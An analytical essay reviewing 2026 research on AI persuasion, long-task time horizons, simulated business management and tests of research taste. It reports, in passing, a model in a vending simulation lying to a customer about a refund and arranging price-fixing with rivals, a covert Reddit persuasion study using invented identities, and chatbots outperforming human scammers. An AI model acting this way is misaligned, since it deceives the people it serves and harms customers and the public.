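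The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the 2026 experiments, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. Simon's distinction between persuasion and manipulation is hard to apply here, because participants could in principle inspect the reasons they received, but hardly anyone can check 37 claims in 14 minutes.

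### From opinions to actions

Changing people's opinions may not change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could persuade 14,779 UK adults to support real causes, such as nuclear disarmament. Participants counted as signing a petition only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

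The strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change minds but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies. AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, and got signatures mainly from those who already did.

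Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence of a correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour, and warn that opinion studies may be a poor guide to actions. The warning is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. The second experiment compared only eight strategies, so its measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8.

Unlike the petition study, the last of the experiments with expert persuaders included humans for comparison, and it measured real donations. It tested Claude Opus 4.6 against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Those who had talked to Claude gave about 21 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

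The study describes this as more than three times as effective. The ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but Claude's lead is clear. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that people may decide differently about fractions of a pound than about serious donations. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither group of persuaders still had a detectable influence on how much they gave.

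### What the experiments leave out

All these participants had agreed to take part and had little at stake. Researchers use small bonuses or simulations partly because realistic tests would be unethical. Prada (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* that participants in a simulated romance and investment scam trusted a chatbot more than human operators and were more likely to do what it asked. But people who know they are in a study may comply more readily than people whose own money is at risk.

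Tests that follow ethical rules can also understate how persuasive a model is. Linch describes a covert experiment in which researchers in Zurich used GPT-4o to post on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts used invented identities, including that of a trauma counsellor, and appear to have ranked around the 98th percentile of real users. OpenAI had put the same model at about the 78th percentile in a test where contractors rated its written arguments. The two tests measured persuasion differently, so lying may not explain the whole gap. Still, Linch argues that the covert study was more realistic because it broke the rules, as malicious users would.

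It is also unclear how well AI systems persuade people who resist. In the experiments against debaters, 48% of those who at first opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. But these opponents were willing to talk. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), every participant talked to an AI, but some believed it was human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, because they thought it could not change its mind, and it persuaded them more. In the quiz, by contrast, people became warier of an AI that had misled them. Tomaino's participants discussed matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, so they had little reason to be wary.

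Other gaps are mostly due to cost. Nobody has compared AI with human persuaders who talk to the same people for months, and the human persuaders would be the main expense. At the £140 an hour that the canvassers received, 975 conversations of 14 minutes cost about £32,000, before any waiting time. Repeating them weekly for six months would cost over £800,000.

Officials, judges, the engineers who supervise AI systems and other experts are hard to recruit in large numbers, and their training might or might not protect them from persuasion. In the experiments against debaters, AI's lead was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0.

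Groups of AI agents working together are expensive to test because participants influence one another. If 50 people share a simulated forum, the forum counts as one observation, so a study with 1,000 participants yields only 20 observations. Researchers could avoid that cost by releasing agents on a real social network, but they would face the same ethical objections as the Zurich team.

Persuasion within trusted relationships is difficult to study because building such a relationship takes months and exploiting it would be wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's persuasive advantage over human strangers may not extend to a friend or a family doctor. An AI system that someone has confided in for a year might have some of the same influence as a friend, but none of these experiments tested that.

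### Altman's forecast and the sceptics

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", as Lee reported in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* (2023). On a narrow reading, the forecast has come true. AI systems were still far from superhuman in general when they started to beat elite debaters at changing opinions by text message. The tests against expert persuaders began in October 2025, when AI agents still failed at nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

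Sceptics reply that the effects are small and come mostly from supplying information. Tadepalli adds that he can't find these effects outside the laboratory. One campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is at most 340 of every 100,000 voters targeted. Republicans paid for about 90% of AI-generated advertising, yet did worse than the polls predicted. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models. None of those operations reached a real audience.

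Some of this evidence is weak. Many things affect election results, and advertisements made with AI don't test how well an AI persuades people in conversation. OpenAI's first report dates from 2024, and investigators are more likely to catch clumsy operations than skilful ones. The response rate is more informative, but Tadepalli gives no figure for human volunteers texting the same voters. The rate therefore shows that AI canvassing reached few people, but not whether it did worse than human canvassing.

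Much of the disagreement depends on whether persuasion includes getting people to listen. The experiments paid participants to stay, so they did not test this skill, and no one knows whether AI is superhuman at it. Outside experiments, a canvasser first has to stop someone from closing the door, and Simon considers attention the real bottleneck. Linch, who defines persuasion broadly enough to include building relationships and influencing whole populations, places current AI between the median person and the median professional. That placement is an overall impression based on visible effects, so it would miss any persuasion that people failed to notice.

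The sceptics are right that the effects are modest, since most of the change in opinion had gone within a year. But "superhuman" means better than humans, and the human persuaders' effects were smaller and faded completely. The sceptics are also right that the AI's advantage comes from information, at least for opinions. Information was the weakest strategy for petitions, so it can't explain the whole advantage, and even if it did, the AI would still have that advantage. In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Binder (2026) argues that an AI could persuade people honestly by finding actions that benefit both sides and presenting the evidence. He regards this as the minimum that a very capable system could do, and expects even that to be well beyond human ability.

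Altman has since worried that a model talking to the whole world could subtly convince people of something without anyone intending it. He described this in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, a Conversations with Tyler episode recorded in October 2025. The host, economist Tyler Cowen, replied that in his experience as a professor, people are hard to persuade. The experiments can't settle the disagreement because they test models instructed to persuade, a limitation that *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) finds in most earlier research. They are also too small. Even the study with the debaters had a margin of error of about 1.5 points on each comparison, so it could not have detected a model that moved everyone by a tenth of a point.

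## What do tests on long tasks show about long-horizon planning?

Most persuasion experiments last about 15 minutes, but an election campaign lasts months, and its organisers must make early decisions whose effects appear much later. METR, a research group that tests AI models, has produced the best-known evidence on how AI systems handle longer work. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours by November on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best figure in March 2025 was about an hour. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold in a year.

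A model can complete a long task without making a long plan, so success on long tasks does not show that these models can plan a day ahead or will soon plan months ahead.

### Steps, delays and other people

People tend to confuse three things that make planning hard. The work may have many steps that depend on one another, as when an engineer traces a fault through a large program. Feedback may come late, as when someone planting an orchard makes a few decisions in a week and waits years to learn whether those decisions were right. Or other people may react, as when a rival answers every price cut with a deeper one.

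METR's tasks have many steps but mostly lack the other two difficulties. A program scores the result, and a model that writes code can usually test its code immediately. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, adds that the original tasks involved no interaction with other agents and had only loose limits on resources.

The tasks require a model to keep a line of work coherent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

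### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do them as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours.

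METR then runs the model six times on each task, with tools for writing and running code. Reviewers check for runs in which the model got its score by cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts p, the model's chance of success, from t, the length of the task:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α is higher for more capable models, and β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the right-hand side is zero. With a β typical of recent models, a model with a 27-hour horizon would have about a 36% chance of succeeding at a 54-hour task.

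The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long a model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% success rate can also combine tasks that a model always completes with tasks that it always fails. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If such a model failed a task, a second try would therefore succeed less than half the time.

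### How reliable are the human times?

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses the 228 tasks that METR used until this autumn. About four people typically attempted each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human completion time, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

Long tasks matter most for measuring current models, but Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that there are far fewer of them and that the times they take people are more often guessed. When METR (2026) expanded the suite in January, the number of tasks of eight hours or longer rose only from 14 to 31. Claude Opus 4.6 then got an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable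 on that suite. The November update added harder tasks, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the longer ones as "estimated" to take people far longer than the old ones.

Errors in human times affect the horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's times were consistently too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The trend itself could be distorted if METR gave its hardest tasks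 to its strongest people, because long tasks would look shorter than they are and recent progress would look slower.

Equal steps on METR's chart may not be equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long were all about equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Difficulty could level off again, or rise unusually fast, beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in METR's older suite.

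### From a day's work to seven weeks' work

If a model can do a day's work, why can't it do two days' work by doing a day's work twice? Ord's answer was that it has to get through both days. A model with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, and the same chance on Tuesday, has a 25% chance of completing both. He proposed that models have a constant chance of failing for each minute that a task would take a person. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

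S(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t/T = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, so under this rule a model's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. In METR's original data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough given the noise.

He withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, known as the Weibull distribution, to METR's data:

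S(t) = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

With k = 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's rule. With k below 1, a model becomes less likely to fail in the next hour the further it gets into a task. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Mineault and colleagues reached a similar result from the ratio of the two horizons. The ratio was about 0.3 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, as Ord's rule predicts, but has been about 0.2 for models since GPT-4 (k = 0.68). For people it is 0.04 (k = 0.36).

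The predicted chance of success on tasks much longer than the horizon depends heavily on the shape of the curve. For a model with a 27-hour horizon, a task of 270 hours (nearly seven weeks of full-time work) has a t/T of 10. A constant failure rate gives a 0.5^10 chance of success, or about 0.1%. With k = 0.68, the exponent is 10^0.68, or about 4.8, and the chance is 3.6%.

| Curve, for a 50% horizon of 27 hours | 80% horizon | Chance of completing a 270-hour task |
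|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | 0.1% |
| Weibull, shaped like recent models | 5.1 hours | 3.6% |
| METR's logistic curve, with the same 80% horizon | 5.1 hours | 13% |
| Weibull, shaped like people | 1.2 hours | 20% |

Estimating success on the 270-hour task means extrapolating to about nine times the length of the longest tasks in the older suite. Two curves with the same 50% and 80% horizons for a model give success rates of 3.6% and 13% on that task, and the existing data can't show which is right. Many jobs need 99% reliability, where estimates also differ. Ord notes that the fitted Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length that METR's curve does.

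If a person and a model have the same 50% horizon, the person does better on very long tasks but worse on short ones, so the human curve isn't clearly better. The ratio of 0.04 is also uncertain, because Mineault and colleagues derived their human curve from only two points. People succeeded at about half of 90-minute tasks and about a fifth of 16-hour tasks. Putting METR's type of curve through the same two points gives a ratio of about 0.09. Ord had also warned that pooling people of different ability makes success fall off more slowly than it would for any one person, so part of the difference between people and models may come from the way METR combined its data.

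Mineault and colleagues attribute the rest of the difference to metacognition: people notice when an approach isn't working and change it, while models tend to persist. This is plausible, but the curves alone don't establish it. If some tasks are harder than others of the same length, the overall failure rate will fall as tasks get longer even if models never recover from mistakes, because the attempts that haven't yet failed will mostly be on the easier tasks. In Nguyen and Fithian's data, a model's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Many failures on long tasks that look like bad luck may therefore reflect a consistent inability to do those tasks.

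Models may be able to finish long tasks even if the curve of their success rate against task length doesn't become more like a human's. From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos, the 50% horizon grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours, while the 80% horizon stayed at about a fifth of the 50% horizon. Developers had in effect stretched the whole curve toward longer tasks. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, models will reach a 50% horizon of 270 hours in about a year and an 80% horizon of 270 hours about nine months later.

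### Running a business

Simulated businesses test more aspects of planning. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs had AI models run a simulated vending machine. Each model started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, ordered stock by email and set prices. No single decision was hard, but an order affected sales weeks later, and the model had to keep track of everything over a run of many millions of words.

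Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the human baseline, a single person who played once for five hours. This comparison is weak evidence that the model is superhuman at running even this business. The model was also erratic. In its worst run it ended with less money than it started with. In one run it wrongly decided that the business had closed and tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. These breakdowns didn't coincide with the model's memory filling up, so a lack of memory doesn't fully explain them.

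*Vending-Bench 2*, from November 2025, extended the simulation to a full year and added suppliers who overcharge, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Gemini 3 Pro led at first with about $5,500, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000. Models that winter could stay solvent for a simulated year but were far from running the business well. The gap may have narrowed since, as it has on most tests with published scores.

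In a version of the test with several competing machines, Opus 4.6 persuaded its rivals to fix prices. This required planning around others who react, and it worked, although it would be illegal in a real market. The rivals were also AI models, which may have been easier to persuade than human shopkeepers. Opus 4.6 also told a customer that it had sent a refund when it had not. A test scored only by the final bank balance rewards such behaviour, so scores can rise because models plan better, because they collude and lie more, or both.

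In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop with real customers in the company's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. It turned down $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and let staff talk it into discounts. It said it would end the discounts but was offering them again within days.

The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, mostly stopped the losses. This was partly because it used newer, better models, and partly because Anthropic had given the shopkeeper tools for tracking customers and stock and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The shopkeeper was still easy to manipulate. When *The Wall Street Journal* hosted a machine in its newsroom, reporters persuaded it to give away its stock, including a PlayStation, and it ended up more than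 $1,000 in debt. Most customers would not try to break it as the reporters did, but a business that deals with strangers will eventually meet some who do.

These trials are more realistic than METR's tasks, but, like Andon Café, they had no human baseline. That makes it hard to tell why a model succeeded or failed, as does the fact that Anthropic's staff changed the tools and the model at the same time. The trials also required less long-range planning than their length suggests. Most of a shopkeeper's decisions, simulated or real, produce a result within days, so a manager can do well by reacting sensibly each morning.

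### Games against people

Strategy games offer cleaner evidence about planning against opponents who react. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private, make alliances and then move at the same time, so each must judge whether the others have reason to keep their promises. In 2022 Meta's CICERO played 40 online games against people, scored more than twice their average, and ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. Because CICERO was a specialised system that combined a language model with a separate program for choosing moves, its results show that machines can plan around human intentions, but not that general language models can do so unaided.

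A game also has fixed rules, a known end and a winner, and a developer can have a program play it millions of times. Someone who launches a company gets one attempt, and the rules may change halfway through, so they have to learn from experience along the way. As of August, general models had barely done this in Epoch AI's repeated board games.

### Is the chart only about tidy software tasks?

Critics of METR's chart object that it covers tidy problems with clear answers, while most work is messy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) supports this objection with internal data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own agents. For example, it compares a projected 80% horizon of 26.7 hours with an OpenAI figure of about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter.

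Naam estimated the 26.7 hours by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons. METR did not measure it, so his comparison mainly tests that extrapolation. But much of the gap remains without the extrapolation. METR's highest time horizon is 27 hours at a 50% success rate, which corresponds to about 5 hours at 80%, or about 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. When Naam compares matched models, the ratio is 33.

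The gap looks smaller at a 50% success rate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves, so their 50% horizon is probably between two and three hours, around a tenth of METR's top figure. The agents apparently fail at some very short jobs and finish some long ones. Their success also varies widely with the type of work: they completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model.

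OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the announcement, the intern works under human direction, and people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. An agent that gets help when stuck can finish much longer tasks than one working alone.

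METR accepts much of the criticism. On its method page, it describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work and reports that models did worse on messier ones. They also did substantially worse when METR had their work judged as a whole rather than only by automatic tests. METR expects horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels. In some fields, the measure doesn't work. Nguyen and Fithian point out that how long a person takes on a video-understanding task hardly predicts whether an AI system succeeds, and the MIT study of everyday work tasks found the same weak link. In its November update, METR also added more open-ended tasks, including some that require judgment.

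METR's reply about context weakens Naam's comparison. A two-hour METR task takes two hours for a newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project. Someone who knows the code might need 20 minutes. If OpenAI's staff judged tasks by how long the work would take them, they would rate the same job as shorter than METR would, which would account for part of the 25-fold gap. The rest presumably reflects real difficulties, such as vague instructions and results that no program can check.

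The chart can also understate what models can do. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes AI systems that completed well-specified software projects worth weeks or months of human work, though imperfectly. Opus 4.6 also solved 14 of 19 METR tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. And because METR excludes work that splits easily into parts, its horizons are weak evidence of what thousands of agents could do together. They may be able to complete a project that would take one person a year if somebody can divide it into day-long pieces. Dividing it well requires planning that METR's clearly specified tasks barely test.

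### Plans that last for months

No test has yet measured whether an AI system can make a plan that takes months to produce results and adjust it well as circumstances change. One obstacle is the amount of work needed to establish a human baseline. If METR wanted 50 tasks of 270 hours each, with four people attempting each one, the attempts would take 54,000 hours of skilled work, or about 27 years for one full-time professional, and many of them would fail.

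Models also change too quickly for a six-month trial, since at the current pace the best model's time horizon would more than triple before the trial ended. A simulation can cover six months in an afternoon because its designers decided in advance what each action would lead to. If they misjudged how customers or rivals would behave, a model could score well with a plan that would fail in reality, or score badly with one that would work.

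Real projects that last months also change in ways no test designer would script, such as when a supplier's owner dies, a law changes, or the person who commissioned the project wants something else. A good planner sometimes has to abandon the original goal, and an automatic score based on that goal would count this as failure. The Remote Labor Index is closer to real commissions, but it scores finished projects and not whether someone should have started them.

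Without tests of plans that last months, it is hard to predict how well a model would carry one out. A model with a 27-hour horizon might lose track of a six-month plan in its second week. It might also manage well by keeping good notes and reviewing them every morning, in which case its horizon on single tasks would greatly understate how far ahead it could plan.

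## Can tacit judgment be tested?

A good manager can sometimes tell that a plan is failing months before the figures show it, without being able to explain how. The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi called such skill tacit knowledge. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he worked out the rule that cyclists follow to stay upright: for a given lean, the tightness of the curve they steer falls with the square of their speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it would not help anyone to ride. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example of recognising a face among thousands without being able to say how.

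Tacit judgment is the same kind of skill applied to decisions, such as which line of research to abandon. It is hard to test in writing because an answer key can contain only what its author could state.

The business-school benchmark in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* tests only for considerations that an instructor has written down. One of its 615 questions is whether a hospital should promote a division chief who is an excellent clinician but clashes with its collaborative culture. A language model marks each answer against a checklist taken from the instructor's solution. Three leading models of early 2026 covered 82% to 88% of the points on the checklists, and covered every point on 32% to 50% of the questions. They can evidently produce most of these considerations. But an experienced hospital director might accept all of them and still decide based on how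 the candidate behaved in one meeting, which no checklist mentions.

Testers can assess tacit judgment without stating its rules when events show whether a decision was good, just as they can see whether someone can ride a bicycle without explaining how to balance. Language models learn largely from examples, as apprentices do, so they may be able to learn skills that nobody can put into words. How well they do seems to depend partly on how quickly and clearly the results of a decision appear.

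### Choosing experiments

An AI researcher who trains a small model can find out within hours whether a change helped. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses this quick feedback to test research taste, the ability to pick good problems, design informative experiments and interpret the results. A participating model reads a problem, such as choosing training data for a language model, and describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, the same one for every participant, runs it and reports back. This continues until the participant has used 40 hours of computing on one chip or 120 hours have passed. A program then scores the best result.

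Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best attempt on each task became the human baseline. A model that reached the same score as the baseline in half the computing time was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient overall, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

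This supports a claim that Opus 5.5 is superhuman compared with the best of two or more experienced researchers at choosing small experiments with quick, reliable scores. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled about every 15 months.

The models reached these results without judging as the experts did. The strongest experts first repeated the same experiment to measure how much its result varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check. Jaffe and Sherburn think models are worse than the experts at deciding whether a result is meaningful, even though the best model is more efficient overall.

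An AI labeller sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by how far they departed from published methods, and found none with a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions had one either, so the result doesn't show that the models lack creativity. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% altered a known component. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something, in which case the test can't separate inventive researchers from competent ones.

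In one experiment, they hid the scoring rule and the scores in four of the tasks, so models had to judge their own progress. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert baseline, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had worked with the scores visible and might also have done worse without them. The result fits the idea that models depend on quick feedback, but it doesn't show that they depend on it more than people do.

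*TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure research taste, separates choosing a problem from choosing how to approach it. TasteVal covers only the choice of approach, and Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they did not measure the ability to pick problems worth solving.

### Forecasting

Forecasting is one of the best tests of tacit judgment, because forecasters don't have to explain how they arrived at their probabilities and events settle most forecasts clearly, though sometimes months later. It works only for questions that someone can word precisely.

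In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* separately compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

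Metaculus normally compares two forecasters by dividing the probability one gave to the actual outcome by the probability the other gave it, then multiplying the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. A lead of 20 points means giving the actual outcome about 1.22 times as much probability, for example 61% instead of 50%. A lead of 0.26 points means a ratio of 1.0026, a difference too small to matter for almost any decision.

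The tie is more informative than the Cup, since winning a single contest takes some luck. A team of ten professionals is also a harder baseline than a typical professional working alone. But the organisers chose the questions, so these contests don't test the ability to notice a problem in the first place, as a finance minister must when a small bank's accounts look odd.

### Judging research proposals

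It can take years to learn whether a research project was worth doing, and nobody learns what the rejected alternative would have found. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. It scored models by their agreement with human researchers because there were no outcomes to check against.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience rated them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They rated the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their ratings.

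The first ratings would have been nearly useless as an answer key. When a researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers from the other pair agreed 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, but it rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only revised ratings in which the researcher was strongly confident. When they also required the two proposals' ratings to differ by at least two points, 92 pairs of proposals remained, with an estimated agreement of 77%.

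On those pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Nearly every other model was within the margin of error of chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at carrying out long tasks. Each model's margin of error is about ten points either way, so their ranking means little, but the gap between the models and the researchers is fairly clear.

The 77% applies only to pairs selected for being clear-cut, so it does not measure how well researchers judge proposals in general. On the unfiltered pairs, experts agreed so rarely that no score based on their preferences could show whether a model was better or worse than they were. Some of the disagreement had ordinary causes. Baig and colleagues analysed the recorded discussions and attributed 17% of disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to one not knowing about earlier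 work. They attributed another 23% to different expectations about how well a technique would work, which is closer to Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge.

Haste probably contributed to the disagreement among the researchers. They had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals alone, or six minutes per proposal, before an hour of discussion. A commenter on *TASTE* at the discussion site LessWrong doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. The models might also have done better with access to a web search.

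When two proposals answered the same research question, models tended to favour the one that answered it more directly, although the instructions said not to focus on this. Removing the question raised their accuracy on these pairs by 17 points, but there were only 18 of them. On the other 74 pairs, where the proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%. Some of its deficit therefore reflects a misunderstanding of the task, which developers could probably correct, rather than a lack of judgment.

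A badly built test of taste can have the opposite flaw and overstate models' ability. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines its own pilot test, in which three experts had chosen the better of two pieces of work in 250 pairs. The preferred piece came first in 95.6% of the pairs, so a program could have scored 95.6% by always picking the first piece. Even with the order shuffled, all five models scored 100% on the book, brand and technology pairs, because those pairs were too easy.

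### METR's judgment tasks

METR, the group behind the time-horizon chart, sees a similar divide in practical work. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes AI agents inside AI companies completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, where progress was easy to check. The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgment and at anticipating what an adversary would do.

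In one judgment task from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-made designs useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

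Both statements can be true if "useful" is the higher standard. A job applicant's trial assignment can earn an interview even if the company would never use the work. A count of useful designs stays at zero until a model meets that higher standard, but the ratings can show improvement before then. The count may also include designs by older models. The word "useful" reached readers through two news outlets, so it may not be METR's own term.

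On this reading, models have improved considerably at designing tests but don't yet save METR's staff any work. Comparing them with people would also require knowing how often METR's researchers find a colleague's first draft useful, which Newsroom America doesn't report. Matt Putz, one of the researchers on the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had already used such material, from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), to evaluate Opus 5.5 in September before its release. The dataset contains 951 critiques of positions in fields such as decision theory, ethics and the philosophy of mind. Experts rated each critique for qualities such as how central its target was to the position, how strongly it attacked that target, and how much of it was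 irrelevant.

Models that were more capable in general tended to do better on this dataset, whereas in *TASTE* several leading models were near chance. One possible reason is that the text of an argument may contain everything needed to judge it. Judging a research proposal also requires predicting how experiments will turn out, often in a field where few people have tried anything similar. If so, models can acquire two abilities at very different rates even when both lack clear feedback.

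### Could the models be right and the experts wrong?

A model that judged proposals better than the experts would sometimes disagree with them and lose marks for it, like a chess program whose moves were graded by weaker grandmasters. This could explain the low scores in *TASTE*.

A rough calculation suggests not. Suppose each researcher picks the truly better proposal with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

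q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77

which gives a q of about 0.87. A perfect judge would agree with the answer key whenever the key was right, and would score 87%. This is above the researchers' 77%, because comparing one fallible researcher with another counts the mistakes of both. Under the same assumptions, a model that scores 60% picks the better proposal about 64% of the time. Noise in the key therefore hides part of the researchers' lead over the models.

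The calculation fails if researchers make the same mistakes, as people in a small field may when they follow the same fashion or had the same teacher. If the answer key were wrong on 40% of the pairs, a perfect judge would score only 60%. An error rate that high would be remarkable on pairs where a researcher was strongly confident and saw a large difference, but it is possible.

The models' behaviour is stronger evidence against the objection. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and models that were more sensitive to order tended to score lower. A superior judge's estimates would not depend on which proposal came first. For most models, the low scores seem to reflect inconsistency rather than insight that the experts lacked.

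The objection is more serious for *IdeaTaste* (2026), which scores AI-written research proposals by how closely they match papers that researchers later published. More than 90,000 proposals matched those papers much less closely than human papers match one another. The models were better at finding the directions a field was working on than at turning them into the concrete approaches researchers later took.

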